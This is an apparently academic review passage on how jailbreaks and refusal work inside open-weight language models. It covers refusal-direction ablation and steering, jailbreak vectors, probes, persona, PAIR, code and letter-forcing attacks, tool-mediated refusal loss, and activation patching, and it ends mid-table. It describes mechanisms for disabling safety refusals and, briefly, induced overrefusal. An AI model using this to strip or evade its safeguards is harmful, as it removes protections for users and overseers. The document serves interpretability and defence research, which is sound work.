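Shida and colleagues describe the rise from one category to five as a synergistic effect. But the table can't show how much of the rise is synergy, because it has no rates for the plain request, the persona alone or the self-assessment alone. There might be no synergy if self-assessment alone succeeded in four categories, but the synergy would be large if it succeeded in none. Adding the persona to the other two parts does not make the attack more successful.

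Shida and colleagues prepared 70 prompts but reported results only for seven categories, which are also too few to settle much. The full attack worked in five categories and the contrast alone worked in one. Even if that one is among the five, an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.125. Results for individual prompts would be more useful, although prompts in the same category might tend to succeed or fail together.

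The proposed explanation is that the extra tasks use up reasoning capacity that the model needs for judging safety. The experiment doesn't test this, because the self-assessment also requires a structured output format, which might affect the answer for other reasons. Replacing the self-assessment with an equally demanding task in ordinary prose, and separately asking for the format without the self-assessment, would help show whether the demand on reasoning capacity is the cause.

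A smaller design that tests every combination can be more informative. In a 2 × 2 experiment on repeated attempts, *Depth, Not Breadth* found that one safeguard failed because of the request's encoding and the other because of variation between attempts.

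## Where models compute refusal

The experiments described so far changed the prompt and scored the answer. With open-weight models, researchers can also record and edit the residual stream while the model processes a prompt. To measure how much a persona or a translation weakens refusal, they first have to find a signal inside the model that produces refusal.

### Deriving the refusal direction

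The refusal direction in the translation studies goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the residual stream at every layer for each template token after the user's message. For each layer and token, they subtracted the average for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones to get a vector r.

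Averaging cancels most of what varies within each group, such as the exact topic, and keeps what consistently differs between the groups. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens gives 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues tested them on another 32 instructions of each kind. They kept the vector that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

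Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, which has the same direction and a length of 1. If x is a vector in the residual stream, the two interventions are

adding the direction: x′ = x + r

removing the direction: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x multiplies the matching entries of r̂ and x and sums the results, which measures how far x extends along r̂. Arditi and colleagues added r at every token, but only at the layer it came from. They removed that direction at every layer and token so that later layers could not write it back.

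Suppose the vectors had two entries instead of thousands, and the averages were (4, 6) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For a harmful request with x = (5, 5), r̂ · x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Removing the direction subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) from x.

| Request | Vector | Amount along r̂ |
|---|---|---|
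| Harmful | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Harmful, direction removed | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Harmless | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Harmless, direction added | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Harmless, direction removed | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Adding the direction moves this harmless request to where the harmful one was. Removing it moves both requests to the same point, so later layers receive the same input for both. (In a real model, the two would still differ in thousands of other entries.) Adding r after removing the direction would give 5 units along r̂, whatever the original amount was, so the two operations don't reverse each other.

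### Necessity and sufficiency in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers, which suggests that refusal normally depends on this direction. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so it is also sufficient to cause refusal. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

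The evidence that this direction is necessary for refusal is weaker in Llama 2. On 159 other harmful requests, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Llama 2 70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. Something other than this direction can apparently still keep these models from complying. Qwen 7B with the direction removed complied about equally often with and without its system prompt.

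Removing the direction had few side effects. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models.

Arditi and colleagues selected each direction because removing it reduced refusal and adding it caused refusal, so its success in both tests doesn't show that a typical candidate would do the same. They describe the result as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract the direction. The experiment also shows sufficiency only in a limited sense, because it adds a large vector at every token, and ordinary prompts may never produce the resulting internal state.

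### Harmfulness or refusal?

Models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. The same problem arises when a persona always appears with the same output instruction. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and the yoga answer is consistent with the direction representing either harmfulness or refusal.

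Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the closing template tokens. Harmful requests that the model answered lay near other harmful requests at the end of the request, but near harmless requests that it answered at the end of the prompt.

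Zhao and colleagues then made the same subtraction at the end of the request to get a harmfulness direction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. The researchers instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally didn't change it.

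The second result is ambiguous by itself, because the refusal direction may simply favour the word "No". An example in the slides by Zhao and colleagues supports that reading. The model first answers "Certainly" for a request about a bomb, and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No", as if the request were harmless. When a reader pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by producing words that express refusal.

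The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions seems to depend on where researchers measure them. A standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Zhao and colleagues report about 0.1 in Llama 2. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) found similarities that were 76% to 97% of the maximum that measurement noise would allow. They measured both directions just before the answer begins, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the request. A model may therefore represent harmfulness at the end of the request and, a few tokens later, represent harmfulness and refusal along largely the same direction. *HARC* (2026) also reports two separable directions, and describes training models to couple them more tightly.

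Papers also use "refusal direction" for the results of different subtractions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't. Rodríguez and colleagues make the same comparison using only harmful requests. This comes closest to holding harmfulness constant, but the requests that a model answers may still be less blatantly harmful.

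### More than one direction

Averaging gives one vector per layer and token, so it can't show whether other directions would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions by adjusting a random vector until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also penalised any direction whose removal changed the answers to harmless requests.

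This penalty reduced the side effects. On Gemma 2 2B, removing the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the new one lowered it only to 51.4. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw may therefore have come from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

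r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

and the vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to each other. If b₁ pointed east and b₂ north, the cone would contain every direction from east round to north. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions rose, especially in small models.

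Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute from the whole vector and may add less of the other as a result. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this when they removed either the averaged direction or a new one at right angles to it. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction not change the cosine similarity between the model's state and the other direction at any layer.

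Several directions nearly met this condition and still bypassed refusals much more often than random vectors did, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together worked better than removing the averaged direction. Removing averaged directions from several layers together brought no such gain, so the independent directions probably affect different parts of the computation.

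It's less clear that the model normally uses all of these directions, because the search selects any direction that changes the output in the right way. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that an optimised suffix can suppress one of the independent directions, so some inputs do affect it. But they designed the suffix to do this, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary prompts. They also trained every direction to produce the same target responses, and acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

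### Features and attention heads

A sparse autoencoder breaks the residual stream into smaller pieces. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each vector from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each v is a feature's direction and each a is its strength, usually zero.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to seven categories of harmful request. For each category, they took the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction and kept those with the largest estimated effect on the first token of a refusal. They labelled the features common to all seven categories "refusal" and the others "harm". They then multiplied the strengths of the harm features by −3 and measured the effect on refusal.

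| Change | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features, harm features reversed | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in refusal features, random features reversed | 5% | 19% |
| Fall in probability of a refusal's usual first word, harm features reversed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Same, random features reversed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Harm features seem to help activate refusal features. In another test, Yeo and colleagues changed the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values. This hardly affected refusals on Llama, which is consistent with harm features acting mainly through refusal features. It had more effect on Gemma, so some of the harm features' influence may bypass the refusal features.

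The random features are a weak control, though, because Yeo and colleagues chose the harm features partly for pointing along the refusal direction and didn't select the random ones that way. Comparing the harm features with other features equally close to that direction would better test whether harm specifically matters.

Part of the refusal direction may also represent a style of speaking. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares refusals with wrong answers and breaks the direction into features for hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one of the features produces the opening token responsible for the causal effect.

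Researchers can also ask which parts of the network write to the refusal direction. Every module adds its output to the residual stream, so the amount along r̂ is a simple sum:

r̂ · x = r̂ · (starting vector) + sum of r̂ · (output of each module so far)

Arditi and colleagues found the eight attention heads in Qwen 1.8B that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. Those heads normally attend to the user's instruction, so they seem to carry information about its content to the point where the answer begins.

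A head's output shows what it writes, but not whether refusal depends on it. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) therefore scores heads by removing them. As *SafeSeek* (2026) describes the score, it is

head's score = average over harmful requests of max(0, P(refusal) − P(refusal without the head))

A second algorithm builds a set of important heads by adding, at each step, the one that raises the total score most. The 2024 paper concludes that certain heads have a large effect on safety, that these heads mostly extract safety-related features, and that models fine-tuned from the same base model share many of them.

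The score as written in *SafeSeek* is biased upward because it counts any rise in refusal probability as zero. If removing a head lowers the refusal probability by 5 percentage points on half the requests and raises it by 5 on the rest, the head's average effect is zero but its score is 2.5 points. Removing heads one at a time can also miss redundant heads, just as removing parts of a prompt one at a time can miss redundant parts.

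Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) report in *SoK: a Comprehensive Causality Analysis Framework for Large Language Model Security* that safety mechanisms in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters are concentrated in layers 2 to 12, and that only 1 to 2% of neurons causally affect safety. Yeo and colleagues found the most effective refusal direction at layer 11 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B. The layer where an intervention works best is not necessarily the layer where the model first detects harm.

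### Why adding doesn't reverse removing

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether turning refusal on takes similar changes to turning it off, as it should if refusal works like a switch. They used questions with two possible answers. One version of each prompt asked for the answer, and the other told the model to withhold it and refuse. They used these artificial refusals, rather than refusals of harmful requests, because the two versions could be matched token for token.

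Liu and colleagues averaged the difference between the refusing and answering states over 256 pairs, and then edited the answering state:

edited state = answering state + λ × average difference

A strength of λ = 1 therefore moves the model the average distance from answering to refusing. In Qwen2.5 7B, λ = 0.5 cut the share of answers from 100% to 0%, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at λ = 2. Between those strengths, the model could fail to answer without properly refusing. This is the reverse of the scoring problem described earlier, because the absence of an answer doesn't establish a refusal.

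Copying whole states between the two runs gave a similar result. Copying the state at one position from the answering run into the refusing run made it give the withheld answer every time, but copying one position the other way did not restore the refusal. Copying three positions that way produced refusals 84% of the time. When the instruction was to give the wrong letter instead of refusing, copying one position worked in both directions, so the asymmetry isn't a general property of overriding instructions.

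Arditi and colleagues did cause refusals in 13 models by adding a direction, but they used a different direction, chose it partly for that ability and added it at every token, so this experiment doesn't contradict their result. Liu and colleagues also found that in Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, the differences between answering and refusing were still concentrated along one direction, yet adding or removing it hardly changed the models' behaviour. Copying whole states still revealed the asymmetry. Tests on harmful requests showed a similar pattern, although Liu and colleagues describe that evidence as weaker and more mixed.

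### Refusal through tools

Models can also refuse less often when they have tools to act on a request. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests both in ordinary conversation and with software tools that could carry them out. With tools, refusal rates fell in every model, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

| Model | Conversation | Tools visible, but told to reply in prose | Told to use the tools |
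|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

The models still represented harm in tool requests. A harmfulness direction found in conversation ranked a harmful tool request above a harmless one 76 to 91% of the time (chance is 50%). But at the same measured level of harm, the models were less likely to refuse with tools than in conversation, especially when that level was fairly low. The gap in refusals therefore seems to come from how the models turn a harm signal into a refusal.

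Rodríguez and colleagues also removed varying amounts of the refusal direction, using requests that a model refused in both settings. In every model where refusal measurably broke down in both settings, it did so in the tool setting after less of the direction was removed. They call this result only suggestive, because the direction may fit one setting better than the other.

A smaller safety margin with tools could also explain this difference. Suppose a request's harm signal measures 10, and the model refuses above 3 in conversation but only above 8 with tools. Refusal then fails once the signal drops by 20% with tools or 70% in conversation, even if the intervention weakens both signals equally. Other evidence does suggest that the mechanisms differ somewhat. In all seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, disabling the neurons most associated with one setting weakened the harm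 signal in that setting more than disabling the neurons most associated with the other setting did.

A test that didn't rely on any direction supported the dose result. An automated search for suffixes, limited to 40 steps, broke refusal more often with tools than without in all seven models tested. The test used only 8 to 12 requests per model, but some gaps were very large, such as 100% with tools and 0% without for Llama 3.1 70B.

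### What remains of the single-direction claim

A single direction can control refusal even if a model has many refusal directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that involved crime or hate speech, were incomplete, or were beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet whichever direction was added, refusals of harmful and harmless requests increased in much the same proportions. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

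Removing a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals almost disappeared, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or similar requests. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals more broadly.

The evidence therefore supports the claim fairly well as a statement about control. In many open chat models, one well-chosen direction can stop most refusals of plainly harmful requests and can cause refusals of harmless ones. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that models compute refusal along only one direction, and in the larger Qwen models, a direction that looks clear in the data can still fail to control refusal.

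A fall in r̂ · x is good evidence that a jailbreak prompt has weakened a signal that usually leads to refusal. Researchers need a separate measurement of harmfulness, preferably at the end of the request, to find out whether the model also stopped recognising the harm.

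## How different attacks change the model's internal signals

A model's answer depends on its residual stream, so the stream must differ in some way between a run in which a jailbreak works and one in which the model refuses. Several groups have compared these differences to find out whether attacks such as personas, optimised suffixes and code formats share one mechanism. If they do, a defender could block many attacks by protecting a single signal.

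### Reversing an attack's shift

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They tested four chat models that many jailbreaks could break and three Llama models that resisted most of them. For each effective type of jailbreak, they calculated a jailbreak vector at a middle layer:

jailbreak vector = average of (state with the jailbreak − state without it), over the same requests

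Both states were measured at the last token of the instruction. The vectors for different attacks pointed in fairly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 on the four vulnerable models. A vector for translation into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, was much less similar to the others, so not every change to a prompt produces this similarity.

Ball and colleagues then reran successful attempts while subtracting a jailbreak vector at every token. The table shows the share that still succeeded, averaged over different vectors and attacks.

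| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without its harmfulness part | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

Subtracting a vector derived from one attack stopped nearly all the others, even between readable prompts and optimised suffixes, which have little in common on the surface. Adding the vectors to plain requests also made models comply more often than adding a random vector did. Subtraction is imprecise, though. Subtracting a random vector of the same length stopped 20 to 43% of the attacks. On Qwen, where the jailbreak vectors looked most effective, subtracting them lowered scores on a general knowledge test by as much as 16 points.

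To find out what the vectors share, Ball and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. Successful attacks moved the model's state away from this direction in most models, but only slightly in MPT 7B. Removing this direction from the jailbreak vectors made them much less effective at stopping attacks on every model in the table except MPT. The altered vectors still stopped more attacks than a random vector did, so reduced harmfulness seems to be a large part, but not all, of what the attacks share.

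How much an attack lowered the model's harmfulness signal did not predict how often it succeeded. Asking for a poem lowered the signal more than almost any other attack, but succeeded only 30 to 63% of the time on the four vulnerable models. On Qwen, a villain persona lowered it less but succeeded about 96% of the time.

The harmfulness direction may also partly represent refusal. Ball and colleagues checked that adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, but adding a refusal direction would do the same. When they recalculated the direction using every token of the request instead of only the last one, the reductions were smaller on all the models except MPT. They also left out Base64 and a letter-substitution cipher, so their results provide little evidence about encodings.

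### Predicting which attempts succeed

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) used a different test and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. (The dataset has 10,800 attempts rather than 10,500, presumably because it includes the 300 plain requests.) Most attacks did poorly, with a median success rate between 2% and 26%, depending on the model.

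Kirch and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. These probes used the state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed. The simplest kind is linear:

predicted chance of success = sigmoid(w · x + b)

where x is the model's state, w and b are learned, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A linear probe can use only one direction, w. Kirch and colleagues also trained two non-linear kinds, a small MLP and a small transformer, which can respond to combinations of signals that no single direction captures.

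When the training data included every attack, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on the missing one. Average accuracy was only 41 to 64% on four of the models, depending on the model and the kind of probe. It was 74 to 79% on Ministral 8B, which the paper says had no explicit safety training. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features of the prompt.

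The poor transfer has other possible explanations. For example, if one attack succeeds 60% of the time and another 2%, a probe can predict success well just by identifying which attack was used, without detecting anything about why attacks succeed. This doesn't help it predict whether an attack outside its training data will succeed.

A probe might also detect a shared signal but set its threshold in the wrong place. On Llama 3.2 3B, no attack succeeded in more than 14% of its 300 attempts, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been at least 86% accurate on each attack. The actual probes, trained on data in which half the attempts succeeded, averaged only 55 to 64% and evidently predicted far too many successes. Accuracy can't show whether they still tended to give successful attempts higher scores than failed ones.

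To test whether the probes had detected anything that affects behaviour, Kirch and colleagues changed the models' internal states on 100 plain harmful requests. For the linear probe, they moved every state along w. For the other probes, they repeatedly adjusted each state in the direction that most changed the probe's prediction. The table shows average compliance across the five models.

| Probe used | Pushed towards compliance | Pushed towards refusal |
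|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Transformer | 24.4% | 12.8% |
| MLP | 41.0% | 4.8% |

The signals identified by the probes therefore influence compliance, and those from the MLP probe had by far the largest effect. Kirch and colleagues infer that the relevant features are non-linear. But the transformer probe is also non-linear, and it raised compliance less than the linear probe did. They also tried 24 settings in each direction for the non-linear probes but only five for the linear one. The non-linear method also adapts its changes to each state, and a more flexible intervention could have a larger effect even if the underlying features were linear.

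The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Ball and colleagues showed that one remedy works against many attacks, but the attacks need not share a cause. A strong push towards refusal may stop attacks that work in different ways, just as paracetamol lowers a fever whatever infection caused it. The failed predictions don't rule out a common cause either, and Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect.

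### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Attacks could also disrupt different stages of refusal. *HARC* tests this by measuring harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal in the closing template tokens, where earlier work found the two directions. The main results come from layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, a late layer where the directions are nearly at right angles.

| Successful attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
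|---|---|---|
| Persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | Suppressed | Active |
| Code format | Near the harmless level | Near the harmless level |

On this evidence, the persona leaves the model able to recognise harm but stops that recognition from producing a refusal, while the code format prevents the model from recognising the harm. The pattern was less clear on Qwen2.5 7B. The code attack again looked like a harmless prompt, but the persona and rewriting attacks left moderate to high levels of both the harm and refusal signals.

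The rewriting result on Llama is puzzling because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active at layer 27. That signal is evidently not enough to make the model refuse. Earlier layers may matter more, since Yeo and colleagues found the most effective refusal direction for this model at layer 11. But the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12, so the two signals are hard to tell apart near the depth where interventions seem to work best.

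PAIR also lowered the harmfulness signal at nearly every layer, including the first few, where the model has done little processing, so some of the reduction probably comes directly from the wording. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the request, which may remove the most alarming words or even change the request to something milder. If the new request is milder, the signal would be lower partly because the request is less harmful.

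*HARC* also measures the signals while the model writes its answer. Both returned to roughly their usual levels for harmful text under the persona and rewriting attacks, and partly returned under the code attack. The paper argues that by then it is too late for the model to change course. For each attack, it measures the signals at the token where they peaked, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible.

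The paper also trains models to activate the two directions together on harmful text. On Llama, this cut PAIR's success rate from 47% to 6%, but cut the code attack's only from 35% to 29%. That fits the proposed mechanism, because the code attack leaves little of either signal for training to strengthen. However, ordinary refusal training on the same examples produced a similar contrast, with success rates of 4.7% for PAIR and 45.5% for the code attack. The training examples may have prepared the model better for rewritten requests than for code, regardless of any change in the two directions.

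### Attacks on several refusal directions

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary models have a single point of failure. They compared harmful requests with and without six attacks, and every attack reduced the similarity between the model's state and the refusal direction, by as much as 83%. Models can have other refusal directions, as an earlier section described, but those evidently don't compensate when an attack suppresses this one.

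Coalson and Hong then trained Llama 3 8B to have backups. Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. They repeated this ten times. In the finished model, the first five directions responded to harmful requests and the other five hardly responded at all. Three attacks reduced the first five by different amounts:

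| Attack | Reduction in directions 1 and 2 | Reduction in directions 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 10–15% | 10–15% |
| AutoDAN and PAIR, which produce readable prompts | 53–58% | 25–45% |

The suffix weakened the signal a little along all five directions, while the readable attacks had a larger effect that varied more between directions. The readable attacks reduced the signal along the first two directions to about the level of a harmless request. If all three attacks weakened refusal in the same way, their patterns across directions should have been more alike.

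But these attacks almost always failed on the retrained model. The suffix succeeded on 1.0% of requests, PAIR on 1.5% and AutoDAN on none. AutoDAN had also failed every time on the original Llama 3 8B. The reductions therefore come from mostly unsuccessful attacks on a specially trained model, and can't show which changes would lead an ordinary one to comply. The directions also leave out much of what this model uses to refuse. Even after Coalson and Hong removed all ten, the model gave harmful answers to only 1% of plain harmful requests.

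### Causes, effects and by-products

A weaker refusal signal under an attack may result from the model starting to comply, rather than cause it to comply. By the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the whole attack, and its internal state already reflects the answer it is about to give. This state will probably differ between compliant answers and refusals, whatever led to them, so attacks that work in unrelated ways could produce similar changes in it.

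The usual measure can also fall without any loss of signal. Cosine similarity divides the amount along a direction by the length of the whole vector:

cosine similarity = (r̂ · x) / length of x

Suppose a plain request produces a state with 3 units along the refusal direction and a total length of 10, so its similarity to that direction is 0.30. If a long story adds unrelated content that increases the length to 15, the similarity falls to 0.20, although the state still has 3 units along the refusal direction. The fall may still affect behaviour, because transformers rescale these vectors before each module processes them. But diluting the refusal signal and suppressing it are different mechanisms, and reporting the number of units along the refusal direction as well as the similarity would help distinguish them.

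Comparing an attack's successful and failed attempts would also help. Ball and colleagues and *HARC* measured harmfulness and refusal mainly in attempts that succeeded. If a persona lowers the refusal signal just as much when it fails, something else must determine the outcome. Kirch and colleagues did compare successes with failures, but their probes combined many attacks and could use any difference that helped predict the outcome.

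Averages can also hide differences between requests. An attack may work on a request about violence for a different reason than on a request about hacking. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore examines one successful jailbreak at a time and looks for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse.

### From whole attacks to their parts

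Researchers who showed that an attack works by weakening refusal would still have to find out which part of the prompt weakens it. Ball and colleagues calculated one of their jailbreak vectors for the Llama models from an attack that combines a hypothetical scenario, instructions not to refuse and an optimised suffix. Subtracting the vector reverses the average effect of all three together. The persona attack in *HARC* has a similar problem, because prompts of that kind usually also include rules about how to answer. PAIR has no fixed set of parts, since the attacking model can use a persona for one request and a false pretext for the next.

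Attributing an internal shift to one part of an attack requires measuring the signal while adding and removing parts, as the factorial experiments did with compliance. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* comes closer to isolating one part, an instruction to answer with a single letter. The study used 3,668 questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B often refused some of these questions in open-ended form but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. On those versions, they answered the often-refused questions correctly about as often as the rest.

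When Llama was given questions it usually refused, its layer 11 activations had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 if the questions were open-ended, and about 0.035 if they were multiple choice. Harmless requests scored about 0.03. Qwen's similarity was also lower for multiple choice, but the difference was much smaller.

The study then varied the text around the question and answer options, which stayed the same, for 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form and answered correctly as multiple choice. The probability that the answer started like a refusal was about 0.5 without an instruction to give only a letter, and about 0.05 with it. A sentence that only introduced the question as multiple choice left the probability at 0.34 to 0.52. Results were similar for three different wordings, and when the instruction moved between the system prompt and the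 user's message. The demand for a letter therefore causes most of the change, and offering a list of options does little by itself.

This is good evidence about the output, but the internal effect is less certain. The study measured refusal by the probability of its usual first word, and an instruction to write a single letter makes every other opening less likely, even when there is nothing to refuse. The refusal direction would be a better measure, but the study compared it only between the complete open and multiple-choice formats, which also differ in their system prompts and in whether they list options. Measuring it with and without the letter instruction, while keeping everything else the same, would show whether the instruction weakens refusal internally or mainly prevents the model from expressing it.

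A further test gives some support to the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter rises quite suddenly at layers 15 to 18, while in the open format the probability of a refusal's first word rises gradually between layers 11 and 25. Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters raised the probability of a refusal's first word from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers made little difference. The new probability was still far below the 0.5 that Llama showed without the letter instruction, and the same intervention did not restore refusal in Qwen.

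## Interventions inside the model that restore refusal

To test whether a weaker refusal signal causes compliance or only accompanies it, researchers can keep the jailbreak prompt fixed, change the model's internal state partway through, and check whether the model then refuses. If it does, the state they changed has some influence on refusal, but it is harder to show that the jailbreak worked by altering that state.

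### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. To find out where a fictional scenario has its effect, an experimenter could take these steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt without the scenario, which it refuses, and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the prompt with the scenario, and confirm that it complies.
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite the state at one layer and one token with the saved state.
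4. Let the later layers continue from the altered state, and score the answer.

If copying a state from a run that refused into a run that complied makes the model refuse, the difference between the two states at that point was enough to change the outcome. Repeating the test at other layers and tokens shows where copying a state has an effect. The experimenter can also copy states from the run that complied into the run that refused and see whether the model starts to comply.

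A patch can replace the whole vector, the output of a single attention head or MLP, or only the amount along one direction v of length 1:

patched state = x − (v · x) v + (v · s) v

where x is the current state and s is the saved one. In the earlier two-number example, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8) and a harmful request had the state (5, 5), which is 7 units along it. Suppose a jailbroken version of the request has the state (6, −2), only 2 units along it. Replacing the whole vector gives (5, 5). Patching only the direction gives (9, 2), which also has 7 units along it but keeps everything else from the jailbroken run.

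Steering, the method behind most of the earlier results on refusal directions, adds the same vector for every prompt. The experimenter has to choose the vector's size, and too large a vector puts the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. Patching inserts a state saved from a real prompt, although that state may never occur alongside the unpatched states around it. Patching also needs corresponding tokens in the two prompts. The closing template tokens are convenient for this because they are the same in every prompt.

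### Refusal can return by accident

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer, and found that changing the model's internal state can restore refusal without undoing what the attack did. Replacing the state at the start of the answer with the average state for harmful requests restored refusal 97 to 100% of the time, depending on the layer. Using the average state for harmless requests worked just as well. Either replacement apparently stopped the model from continuing the supplied text, so it defaulted to refusing.

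A convincing experiment includes a patch of the same kind with unrelated content, which should not restore refusal. It also includes harmless requests, because a change that makes the model refuse everything reveals little about a particular attack.

Copying activations in both directions can show whether an attack's internal changes depend on each other or are redundant. Comparing the effect of using each part of a prompt alone with the effect of removing only that part can show the same for the parts of the prompt.

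### The harm signal under role play

Before changing anything inside their models, Chowdhury and colleagues measured what role play does to the difference between harmful requests and their harmless counterparts:

contrast = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless counterparts

score = (contrast with role play · contrast without it) / (length of contrast without it)²

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along its original direction as it was without role play, and 0 means none of the contrast remains along that direction. They calculated the score separately over the tokens of the request and over the template tokens where the answer begins. They also separated the requests for which role play removed the refusal from those the model still refused. The scores below are averages over the last quarter of the layers, on AdvBench.

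| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Start of answer, refusal lost | Start of answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
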